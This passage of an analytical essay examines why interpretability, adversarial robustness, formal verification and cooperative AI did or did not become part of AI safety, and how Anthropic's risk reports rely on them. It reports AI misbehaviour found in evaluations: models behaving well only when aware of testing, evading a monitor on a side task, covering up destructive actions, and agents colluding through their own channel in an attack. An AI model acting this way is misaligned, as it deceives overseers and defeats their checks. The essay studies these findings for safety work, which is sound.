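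Hendrycks gives funders a larger role: Transformer quotes him attributing the recent surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. This plausibly explains the surge, which brought many students and academics into the field after 2021. Transformer also quotes a 2024 paper by Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe on what attracted academics: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." But the money that drove the surge cannot have created the first teams inside companies, because they existed before it.

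Adversarial robustness is close to a damaging counterexample to the funding explanation, because developers came to use the field's work although most of its support came from outside AI safety. Universities, technology companies and the American military paid for most of the early work, for reasons that had little to do with AI catastrophe. Donors worried about AI risk did support non-profits such as Redwood Research and FAR.AI, which argued for the subject, but their funding was small compared with the rest of the field's. Safety funders mostly followed the companies, and Open Philanthropy gave adversarial machine learning a heading in a major funding call only after users had been jailbreaking chatbots for two years.

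Formal verification and cooperative AI test the opposite claim, that money is enough. ARIA has funded verification with a large budget since 2024, but Anthropic and Google used it on ordinary software, not to guard frontier AI. Within months of its agenda, cooperative AI had staff at DeepMind and, slightly later, a well-funded charity, but five years on developers had adopted few of its techniques.

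The date of a programme's first safety grant can be misleading. Ren and colleagues point out that researchers have a reason to describe capability work as safety work when they apply to safety funders. They also think that people often accept research as relevant to safety because a well-known safety team produced it. A first grant may therefore mark when a researcher changed a project's description and little else about it. This problem affects robustness and interpretability more than cooperative AI, because academics had worked on robustness and interpretability for years under other names.

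The largest gap in the record is companies' own spending. Frontier developers do not publish budgets for interpretability, jailbreak testing or multi-agent safety, and much of the cost is hidden in salaries and in computing that several teams share. Access to an unreleased model has no price, though for some experiments it is worth more than a grant. Transformer reports that the average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, so a modest company team could easily cost more than a whole round of university grants. If so, the public figures cover the smaller part of the money, and a programme that receives little grant funding may still be well funded inside a company.

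## Did separate venues and training routes keep the programmes apart?

Safety researchers and robustness researchers had little contact for most of a decade, possibly because they belonged to different research communities. Funding explains little of the distance between them. Researchers pick up problems from the people they train under, the conferences they attend and the things they read, and these differed across the four programmes.

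### What safety researchers publish at conferences

Silva's November 2026 study starts with 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted for their main programmes between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three language processing and three the ethics of AI. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract in two stages.

1. The model put every paper into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. When unsure, it chose safety or ethics, because the next stage could still remove a paper that did not belong. This left 3,172 safety papers.
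2. With longer instructions, the model judged how central safety was to each of these papers, dropped those in which it was a side issue, and assigned a subject to the remaining 2,182.

Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 per cent of all accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent). The share grew fastest between 2023 and 2024, when the number of papers went from 160 to 580.

| Subject | Safety papers, 2020–2025 |
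|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures) | 422 |
| Alignment training | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 |
| Safeguards | 124 |
| Multi-agent safety | 19 |
| Formal verification | No category |

On these figures, interpretability is six times as large as adversarial robustness and forty times as large as multi-agent safety. Much of the difference comes from the sorting rules. They exclude robustness work on narrow vision models, which was most of the field's work before 2022, but include interpretability work on toy models. Silva also lists red-teaming separately, though most people would count a paper on jailbreaking a chatbot as robustness research. Red-teaming, adversarial robustness and safeguards together total 673 papers, nearly as many as interpretability. Verification has no category because Silva treats it as reliability research.

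These rules suited Silva's purpose of finding out whether safety research deals with harm to Black communities. (None of the 2,182 abstracts named those communities.) But the rules make the table a poor guide to the relative size of the four programmes.

The count also depends on the choice of conferences. None of the ten specialises in security, formal methods or multi-agent systems, and workshops, journals, preprints and company reports are left out. Silva found only two papers on AI control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is working against its developers. Companies and non-profits have written a good deal about control, but mostly elsewhere. The count of 19 papers on multi-agent safety may be low for the same reason.

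Silva used a second language model to check the first. The two agreed in 98 per cent of cases on whether to keep a paper. They agreed less well on whether safety was central to a paper, scoring 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, though a human reader who looked at 34 of their disagreements sided with the first model in 29. The thirteenfold rise in safety's share is far too large for such errors to explain, but a figure as small as 19 is less reliable.

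The mix of subjects also changed between 2020 and 2025. The share of safety papers on understanding models fell from 56 to 33 per cent, although the number of such papers rose from about 19 to about 417. The share on attacking, defending, testing or constraining models rose from 18 to 60 per cent. Silva links this shift to the spread of chat models.

### Broader definitions and an older map

Robustness looked much larger on an earlier map of the research. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used a database at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that groups papers by how they cite each other. They searched for groups with many papers on robustness, interpretability or reward learning (teaching a system what people want), and kept eight groups with 15,197 papers. Three groups on robustness had a total of 6,154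 papers, and two on interpretability had 5,004. Toner and Acharya called robustness the clearest and most cohesive of the three areas. The largest group, with 4,406 papers, dealt almost entirely with adversarial examples.

Formal verification appeared within robustness on this map, in a group of 781 papers on testing and verifying machine learning systems. Researchers trying to prove properties of neural networks were evidently citing work on attacking those networks. Toner and Acharya did not search for work on cooperation between agents.

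They also found a separate group of 1,268 papers on the future and risks of AI, whose most-cited works included *Superintelligence* and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Around 2021, papers about the dangers of advanced AI mostly cited one another and had weaker links to the technical literature on robustness. This is good evidence that AI safety and robustness had separate literatures. But the technical literature on interpretability was in a separate group too, and its most-cited paper was a 2014 study of image networks by two academics. Interpretability still became part of AI safety, so having a separate literature does not seem to be enough to keep a programme out.

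Broader definitions of AI safety include all four programmes. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, whose search ended in November 2023, found that the vocabulary of adversarial attack and defence formed its own cluster. About 10 per cent of the 383 papers they reviewed offered algorithms with mathematical proofs and often no experiments, and some others trained groups of agents to cooperate safely. Their review left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites they describe as central to certain communities, and this kind of omission can easily make the field look more unified than it is.

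Roytburg studied who writes papers with whom, which is closer to the question of who meets whom. The study covered twelve conferences, including SaTML, which is devoted to secure and trustworthy machine learning, and found that over 80 per cent of collaborations stay within either safety or ethics. But its keywords for safety included both robustness and formal verification, and an interpretability researcher who writes a paper with a robustness researcher counts as staying within safety, so the study cannot show whether the four programmes were apart.

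Even safety and ethics are only partly separate. Two researchers are one step apart if they have written a paper together, two steps apart if they share a co-author, and so on. Within five steps, Roytburg could connect 23.6 per cent of pairs of safety researchers, 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers and 16.9 per cent of pairs with one of each. Mixed pairs were thus slightly more likely to be connected than pairs of ethics researchers, but less likely than if the labels had been random. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between the fields. The figure was still 53 per cent when Roytburg shuffled the labels at random, so a few authors would lie on most of these routes in any network of this shape.

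### Where each programme publishes

The conferences and websites that researchers use determine which strangers hear about their work.

| Programme | Main outlets | Likely audience |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability | Company web pages and forums, and since about 2023 also machine learning conferences | Alignment researchers, company staff and safety funders |
| Adversarial robustness | Machine learning conferences such as ICLR and NeurIPS, and computer security conferences | Machine learning academics, company researchers and security specialists |
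| Formal verification | Formal-methods conferences such as CAV | Logicians, chip designers and engineers of critical software |
| Cooperative AI | Machine learning conferences, and multi-agent conferences such as AAMAS | Game theorists, roboticists and researchers who train groups of agents |

Formal verification best fits the idea that separate venues kept the programmes apart. The Stanford team presented Reluplex in 2017 at CAV, a verification conference whose audience was mostly interested in circuits and programs. Someone could build a career in that community without meeting an alignment researcher, and few alignment researchers had a reason to attend.

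The idea that separate venues and training routes kept programmes apart fits adversarial robustness much less well. Its founding papers appeared at ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, and Google and OpenAI staff wrote some of the best-known ones. People at those companies who worried about AI catastrophe could hear about adversarial examples from colleagues. Cooperative AI also had an audience at the main conferences, where its contest involving language-model agents took place, and most of the people who wrote its founding agenda worked at DeepMind.

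### Two groups studying the same models

Interpretability offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because two groups studied the insides of language models with similar methods and only one belonged to the AI safety community. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives a history of the split. Saphra and Wiegreffe both come from the older group, academics in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language.

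NLP researchers had been publishing analyses of what neural networks learn about grammar since 2016. Their workshop, BlackBoxNLP, began in 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular at the field's conferences. In 2020 the main conference, ACL, gave the subject its own track. Toner and Acharya found a group of NLP papers that included some work of this sort, but left the group off their map because they judged only about 16 per cent of its papers relevant to interpretability. They called that estimate especially tentative because it was hard to tell which papers were relevant.

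Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish his work on circuits from the saliency maps that were then standard for images. The contrast made sense for images, but when his group moved to language models in 2021, researchers in that field were already using probes, studying single neurons and altering a network's activations to test their explanations.

The newcomers differed more in background than in method. Many came from outside NLP or even outside machine learning, often drawn in by the argument that language models might threaten human existence. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the alignment community opposed all formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Saphra and Wiegreffe think the mechanistic researchers may have mistaken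 the academics' absence from the forums for a lack of interest, when many academics did not know the discussions existed.

When mechanistic papers began to appear at conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media that the newcomers ignored about five years of work and reinvented its tools. One example of the confusion over what counted as mechanistic is activation patching, in which a researcher copies some activations from one run of a model into another to see which change the answer. In a 2022 guide, Nanda classified the technique as mechanistic but the paper he credited with it as non-mechanistic. Others had applied the technique to neural networks two years before that paper. Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that "mechanistic" had come to describe a paper's authors more than its methods.

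The separation probably slowed the newcomers down. By 2019 NLP researchers had found that a carelessly designed probe could seem to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained network, and they had begun to insist on proper baselines. In 2025 researchers testing sparse autoencoders were at first similarly misled by weak baselines. The older papers had warned of this problem, though nobody can know whether reading them would have prevented the mistake.

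Since then the two groups have moved closer, mostly because NLP researchers have adapted to the newcomers. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that NLP researchers increasingly call their own work mechanistic because the label attracts students, grants and attention. A year later, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) found that academics had still not broadly adopted the word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes once-scattered research communities as increasingly converging under the term. In 2024 mechanistic researchers still preferred general machine learning conferences and their own workshops to the specialised NLP venues, despite invitations from the founders of BlackBoxNLP.

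The academic group had the usual marks of an established field, including peer review, a popular workshop and a conference track, but the AI safety community adopted the mechanistic group instead. The most obvious difference is that the mechanistic group had personal ties to the safety community and shared its motives. It also had teams inside AI companies and the bolder aim of reverse-engineering a whole model.

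### How newcomers enter the field

The AI safety community has its own ways of recruiting and training researchers. Saphra and Wiegreffe mention student societies at elite universities that discuss existential risk and interpretability over free meals. A student might then read the forums, take advice from a careers organisation and apply to a mentoring programme. The best known, MATS (originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), has paired newcomers with established researchers since 2021. Saphra and Wiegreffe call it a key point of entry to interpretability for people from outside machine learning. In *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, says Apollo almost certainly would not exist without MATS.

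Interpretability featured in 52 per cent of the final presentations in one MATS cohort, according to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. The programme accepted 63 of 429 applicants that winter. The organisers estimated that the whole field had about 500 technical researchers, so the cohort was equivalent to about an eighth of it. They worried about steering the field by accident and planned to reduce interpretability's share of the programme.

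By then the four programmes had some contact with each other. The mentors that winter included Nanda; Dalrymple, of the guaranteed safe AI proposal; Andy Zou, who had led the work on the automated attack on chatbots; and Jesse Clifton, who wrote one of the 2020 agendas on conflict between advanced AI systems. A newcomer in Berkeley could have met people from all four programmes, but was much more likely to end up working on interpretability.

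The way MATS chooses mentors may help explain this. The organisers ask how much a mentor's agenda would reduce catastrophic risk and what experts they trust think of the mentor, which favours people the community already knows. They also ask whether universities already supply the mentor with students. This is sensible for a charity that wants to add something new, but it counts against established academic fields such as robustness and verification, where professors have their own doctoral students. In interpretability, Nanda ran a month-long online course for his applicants and used its final research project to help decide whom to accept, so the field had a tested way of training beginners in groups.

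The pattern was still visible in 2026. The same advertisement for summer places invited people to start careers in alignment, interpretability, security and governance, so interpretability was the only one of the four programmes it named. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research*, which sets out the tracks for winter 2027, gives interpretability as an example of empirical work. The theory track includes the theory of mechanistic interpretability, and MATS says some of the track's projects touch on formal verification. No track is named after any of the four programmes, but each contains several streams led by individual mentors, so a track can include a programme without being named after it.

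Some academics from the robustness side now train safety newcomers too. Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer security professor known for her work on adversarial attacks, co-led one of the 137 projects that SPAR, another mentoring scheme, listed for spring 2026. The project applies an interpretability method to a worry from alignment, looking inside models for signs of deception and trying to stop harmful actions before the models carry them out.

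### Insularity and speed

Critics think a community that trains, funds and publishes its own members will stop noticing its mistakes. The publication Transformer describes a field concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where researchers, funders and company staff are often friends, housemates or partners. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher needs the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment is not enough. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities told him they did not publish in the usual venues because they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write machine learning papers, and were too busy.

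A group of researchers quoted by Transformer compares studies of scheming AI with attempts 50 years ago to teach language to apes, in which researchers who badly wanted a certain result tended to see it. They point out that a small, overlapping set of authors who already believed very powerful AI was near wrote most of the papers on scheming. They want better evidence because they take the danger seriously.

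The main defence of posting research on forums instead of putting it through peer review is that the field cannot wait. Hobbhahn says even the fastest conferences take about three months, and compares three months at the frontier of AI to three years elsewhere. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, says it is much easier to work with someone he knows than to vet a stranger. Peer review in computer science also has problems, since overworked reviewers increasingly hand papers to chatbots. Most machine learning researchers already post their papers online before review, so a forum post departs less from normal practice than it would in medicine.

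Academics also helped keep the communities separate. Krueger says that until quite recently most of them dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Saphra compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. In 2015, a young researcher worried about AI catastrophe would have found few professors willing to supervise work on it.

Speed is a good reason to publish before review, but a poor reason to skip outside checks afterwards. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for such checks in a pilot sample of ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack that tested its main claim, although nine discussed their limitations. One person coded the papers, and with so small a sample the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28 per cent. Navaie did not code ordinary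 machine learning papers for comparison, so the result does not show that insularity is to blame.

The community has sometimes corrected itself. The strongest evidence against sparse autoencoders came from researchers who had put work into them and published their disappointing results without waiting for a conference. Commercial secrecy may now be a greater obstacle to outside checks than the habits of the forums. From about 2022, companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind restricted what their staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee told the publication Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed the company's research papers, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances.

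### Prestige did not bring robustness in

The safety community took up interpretability and left robustness to academics, although robustness had higher standing in academic machine learning. By early 2022 one of the founding papers on robustness had more than 6,000 citations, and robustness had a larger literature than interpretability on Toner and Acharya's map. Mechanistic interpretability had a few dozen people who wrote mostly for websites. Peer review was therefore neither necessary for a programme to enter AI safety nor enough to bring it in.

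Personal contact explains more, including why mechanistic interpretability entered the field while its academic counterpart stayed outside. It doesn't explain everything, because robustness researchers had contacts as well. Christiano wrote a paper with Goodfellow and Carlini, for example, and Carlini gave a talk in which he offered alignment researchers good reasons not to join him.

Academic prestige may have kept robustness research away from safety problems. Toner and Acharya suggest that the prestige of work on adversarial examples may have led researchers to neglect related topics. This is speculation, but it fits the finding by Gilmer's group that dozens of papers used nearly the same rules. For a doctoral student who needed a conference paper, improving a score on small changes to images was a safer goal than studying a vague question about an AI system with its own aims. On this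 account, conferences kept the fields apart through the work they rewarded, even when researchers from both fields attended.

The gap between robustness and safety research closed quickly after ChatGPT's release, which let anyone with an internet connection attack a system that mattered to safety researchers. By 2025, jailbreaks and defences against them made up a large part of the safety papers that Silva counted. Robustness researchers did not first have to change employers, find new mentors or join a forum. They kept going to the same conferences, and Carlini moved to Anthropic only later.

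Separate venues were a barrier for formal verification, but not the main one. Formal verification had well-known advocates among safety researchers from 2015, but the people they persuaded still had no way to verify a large network. Cooperative AI had good contacts and a place at the main conferences, which helped it win funding and staff early but did not give it techniques that worked on language models.

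## Which programmes do AI companies rely on when they judge a model safe enough?

A research programme can have supporters, staff and a budget inside a company without affecting what the company releases. Frontier developers now publish hundreds of pages on why they consider each new model safe enough, and these pages are the best public evidence of which methods they rely on. The evidence is one-sided because each company is defending its own decision and can choose what to withhold. Outside reviews, especially METR's, provide a partial check.

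### Frameworks, system cards and risk reports

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on catastrophic dangers. It sets out which capabilities the company considers dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it will do if a model has them. A system card reports the tests of a particular model. In a risk report, the company covers its models together, including some that only its staff use, and argues that they pose a stated level of danger.

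Anthropic publishes all three. Its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from 2023. Until early 2026, Anthropic used it to assign each model an AI Safety Level, with stronger protections required at higher levels. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the procedure. Specialist teams tested the model's abilities in biology, hacking and AI research, and counted the highest score any version reached during training. A separate team then criticised their findings. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision.

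Version 3 of the policy, which Anthropic first applied to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, gives risk reports a larger role. Anthropic must publish them regularly and, if it releases a model significantly more capable than those in the last report, explain how the new model changes the analysis. As Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the policy advocate Nathan Calvin objected that version 3 abandons Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop, whatever its rivals do, when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. That flexibility makes the removal test harder to apply, because outsiders can see from a fixed rule which evidence a decision needs, but any piece of evidence can carry any weight in an overall judgement.

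Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview gives four conclusions about catastrophic risk, which rest on different kinds of evidence.

| Danger | Anthropic's conclusion | Main evidence | Programme involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical and biological weapon | Very low risk, but not negligible | Safeguards against misuse | Adversarial robustness |
| New types of chemical and biological weapon | Low risk, with substantial uncertainty | Trials and tests of what the model can do | None of the four |
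| A misaligned model | Very low risk, but higher than for earlier models | Tests of behaviour, monitoring and security | Interpretability, in a supporting role |
| AI that greatly speeds up AI research | Below the policy's threshold, with less confidence than for any earlier model | The pace of progress and its causes | None of the four |

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, for defensive security work, because capability tests showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. This decision attracted the most attention, but it did not follow from any of the conclusions above, and the company states that its policy did not require it. Anthropic said that during this limited release it would develop the safeguards that a general release would need.

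### Jailbreak resistance as a condition of release

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability. In May 2025 Anthropic lost confidence in that argument for biological weapons. In a trial where people planned how to acquire such a weapon, those who used Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold, so it released Opus 4 under the stricter AI Safety Level 3.

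That level made resistance to jailbreaks a condition of deployment. Anthropic had to show, by having people attack the system, that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous help from it consistently, so an occasional lapse would not breach the standard. To meet the condition, Anthropic relied mainly on the classifiers it had developed to stop universal jailbreaks.

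Evaluators check the model's ability and its safeguards separately. They measure dangerous knowledge on a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, so that they don't mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge. They then attack the version with safeguards and compare what they can extract with what the helpful-only version provides. Some testers come from outside the company. The Opus 4.6 card lists biological red-teaming with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several outside groups, including government bodies, before deciding how to release it.

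Anthropic's June 2026 releases come close to a real removal test. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as the same underlying model. Fable, the version available to the public, has classifiers on top. Anthropic does not make the model generally available without them. It can replace the classifiers with vetting and contracts for selected customers, but not for millions of strangers.

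Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far but withheld it from the public. Two months later, in June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 behaved slightly less well than Mythos Preview in its alignment tests, yet it released Mythos 5 to the public as Fable 5. Better alignment scores therefore cannot explain the release. New safeguards are the most likely explanation, although competition and the head start given to defenders may have contributed.

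In a reply to Calvin that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei also says the biological safeguards are commercially costly. He says Anthropic keeps them because its trials produced worrying results and because it has detected and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Anthropic probably does treat the safeguards as necessary, since it pays for them even though they also block harmless requests.

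This reliance covers only part of what robustness researchers study. The cards also report on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an agent will read. Anthropic tests agents that write code, operate a computer or browse the web against attackers who adapt to the defences. Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Customers care a great deal about such results, but none of the four conclusions about catastrophic risk is mainly about prompt injection, so Anthropic could make the same case for them without the benchmark.

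Interpretability contributes to the classifiers' success, because the version designed for commercial use includes probes on the model's activations. Without the probes, Anthropic could probably get similar protection by running larger classifiers on more of the traffic, but this would cost more. The decision to release relies on the safeguard as a whole, which the probes help make affordable.

### White-box findings from Sonnet 4.5 to Mythos

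Anthropic uses interpretability more directly in its alignment assessments, where it checks whether a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested. The question became urgent in September 2025, when researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested and its misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of roughly 8 per cent.

The finding changed how much Anthropic could infer from its own tests, and the company called it an urgent sign that the scenarios needed to be more realistic. It did not change the decision to release Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic described as its most aligned model up to then.

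By February 2026 the technique had become routine. Anthropic's researchers suppressed Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested during a broad automated audit of its behaviour, in scenarios that tempt an agent to harm its employer, and in tests of deception and flattery. They also did so in a test of biological knowledge, where a model that recognised the test might fail on purpose.

The Opus 4.6 assessment used several other methods.

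- Activation oracles are language models that researchers train to answer questions about another model's activations.
- Attribution graphs trace which internal features contributed to an output.
- Model diffing compares the internals of two versions of a model to find out what training changed.
- Features from sparse autoencoders served as clues to what the model was representing.

Anthropic found some increases in misaligned behaviour. Opus 4.6 was better at carrying out a suspicious side task without alerting a monitor, and it sometimes took risky actions on a computer without asking. The company concluded that none of this reached a level that "affected our deployment assessment".

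The hardest judgement about Opus 4.6 was whether it could automate AI research, and white-box analysis played little part in it. The model's scores had roughly reached the level below which Anthropic could simply rule out the danger. The company relied instead on its staff's impressions of the model's work on long, complex tasks and on a survey of employees. It also wrote a separate report on sabotage risk so that its compliance would not depend on such a subjective assessment.

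The Mythos Preview card, published two months later, has a white-box section of about 32 pages, a third of its alignment assessment. The two white-box sections in the Opus 4.6 card total 11 pages. For Mythos Preview, researchers monitored activations across many training transcripts. They studied what the model represented internally when it took destructive actions or covered up what it had done, and how later training affected those representations. They also measured the model's unstated awareness of being tested and of being graded during training.

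Behavioural tests cannot replace this work, because none of it can be done by reading the model's answers. Yet Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which makes the formal case about Mythos Preview, gives it a modest role. The case consists of evidence that the model is unlikely to attempt serious sabotage and evidence that monitoring and security would probably stop an attempt. For earlier models, Anthropic argues mainly that they lacked the ability to hide a harmful goal through months of heavy use, then adds that it is "further reassured by the limited amount of white-box interpretability-based investigation" on recent models.

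The argument would still stand without that sentence. The white-box results may matter more indirectly, because the update also discusses whether Mythos Preview behaves well only when it recognises a test. If researchers had found that suppressing this awareness made the model dangerous, the behavioural evidence would have lost much of its value. Under the removal test, a method counts if it could have stopped a release, but outsiders do not know how bad a result would have had to be to do that, except that the 8 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 was not enough.

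There is one sign that alignment findings could stop a model. Anthropic was worried enough about Mythos Preview to hold a 24-hour alignment review, its first of this kind, before giving an early version to staff across the company. The version passed. The company later admitted to errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security during the model's development, and wrote that the same rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

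Later risk reports have not made interpretability more prominent. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic gave about a page to "exploratory interpretability investigations", one of several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case about misalignment on eight claims, none of which has interpretability in its heading. White-box work bears most directly on the claim that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic supports that claim with experience of earlier models, attempts to produce misaligned models on purpose, an examination of how it trained the current ones, and the alignment assessment, which includes white-box results.

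There is no sign in any of these cases that a release depended on a white-box result. Anthropic now regularly uses the method to investigate its models, which is more than most research programmes achieve, but the findings have so far agreed with decisions that the company could defend on other grounds.

### Formal verification and cooperative AI

The system cards for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview each have more than a hundred headings, and none concerns formal verification. Neither do any of the eight claims in the August risk report. Anthropic's large project to prove that software libraries cannot crash began with a security problem in the outside world, and the company has not used it to argue that its own models are safe.

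Formal verification has an obvious use here, because verified software could strengthen the barriers that would block a misaligned model. The April update lists several of these barriers, including protection of the model's weights, review of code changes and "sandboxes", closed environments in which agents run.

However, proofs would not have prevented some of the failures that Anthropic has disclosed. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a critical reading of the August document, lists an instance of agents running unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources. A verified sandbox does not constrain an agent that someone has started outside it.

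Cooperative AI has a slightly larger presence. The February risk report and the April update each have a short passage, under a page in April, headed "Limited opportunity for collusion". Anthropic argues there that its models have few chances to conspire, and the argument does not depend on any method from cooperative AI research. OpenAI's agents had found their own way to communicate for the July attack on Hugging Face, which showed how fragile such an argument can be. Collusion does not appear in the headings of the eight claims Anthropic made in August.

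Elsewhere in the cards, groups of agents appear mainly as a way to get better results. The Opus 4.6 card, for example, reports in its capabilities section how well teams of agents search for information. The closest thing to a safety test of agents with competing interests is the set of vending-machine simulations by Andon Labs, which contributed to the alignment assessments of both models. Those simulations may have influenced how Anthropic trained a later model, but Anthropic's conclusions about catastrophic risk would be the same without them.

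### METR's reviews and the argument from limited capability

Anthropic began publishing outside reviews of its arguments in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. The two internal reviewers were Daniel Ziegler, who had led Redwood's experiment with injured story characters, and Evan Hubinger, who had published Olah's case for interpretability in 2019. People from the adversarial robustness and interpretability programmes therefore helped judge the argument, whatever weight it gave their methods. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR, the external reviewer, broadly agreed with the conclusion but disputed parts of the reasoning.

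Later reviews were more critical of the reasoning. In March, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence on sabotage by Opus 4.6 clearly, but wanted more analysis in places. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the February risk report did not adequately support the claim that there was very little risk from models automating research.

The most important review for the four programmes came on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the August report's argument about misalignment. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or to alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not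 confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

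A simple calculation shows why their reason matters more than their verdict. For a misaligned model to cause a catastrophe, it must have a dangerous aim, be able to carry it out, and get past the safeguards. Multiplying the probabilities of these three conditions gives the overall risk. The figures in the table are invented.

| Situation | Has a dangerous aim | Is able to carry it out | Safeguards fail | Overall risk |
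|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited model, weak evidence of safety | 20% | 1% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Capable model, same evidence | 20% | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| Capable model, strong evidence | 1% | 50% | 10% | 0.05% |

Suppose that white-box analysis has reduced the estimated chance of a dangerous aim from 30 to 20 per cent. For the limited model, this lowers the risk from 0.15 to 0.1 per cent, and a company would call either figure low. For the capable model, it lowers the risk from 7.5 to 5 per cent, and neither figure would be acceptable. The analysis therefore doesn't change the company's judgement of either model. It would do so only if it were strong enough to bring a capable model's risk down to an acceptable level.

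The calculation is too favourable to the company in one respect, because it treats the three factors as independent. A more capable model is also better at hiding its aims, so behavioural tests reveal less about it than about a weaker model. Anthropic's August report reflects this dependence. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the first limitation it lists is that this claim may be wrong. If it is wrong, much of the evidence for the report's other claims is weaker too.

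Evaluators already struggle to establish what models cannot do. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not reliably automate several weeks of frontier research, partly because the model made poor choices on an open-ended task and partly because of information from Anthropic. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mostly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also edit the summary that appeared in its system card.

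In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The basis for the verdict on misalignment may therefore not hold for many more models.

Interpretability researchers can reasonably argue that companies will need their work most once they can no longer call a model safe because its capabilities are limited. But a company would then need strong assurance that the model has no dangerous aim, and finding some problems would not provide it. Nanda and others have largely given up on using interpretability for that purpose. Formal verification could help with the last factor in the calculation by making some barriers hold however capable the model is, but only where developers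 have built and verified them.

The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited usually concerns what one model can do. But METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack found that a group of agents had achieved things none could have achieved alone, so an upper limit on one agent's capabilities does not apply to a group. The argument is therefore sound only if someone has measured what groups can do, and few people outside cooperative AI have experience of testing groups. Neither Anthropic nor METR's October review makes this case for cooperative AI prominent.

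Adversarial robustness is in the strongest position because the October review does not apply to its main use. When the risk is that someone will seek a model's help with a known type of biological weapon, Anthropic claims that its safeguards will hold. Progress in capabilities has ruled out the alternative argument that the model is too weak to help. Each more capable model also increases the harm that a successful jailbreak could do.

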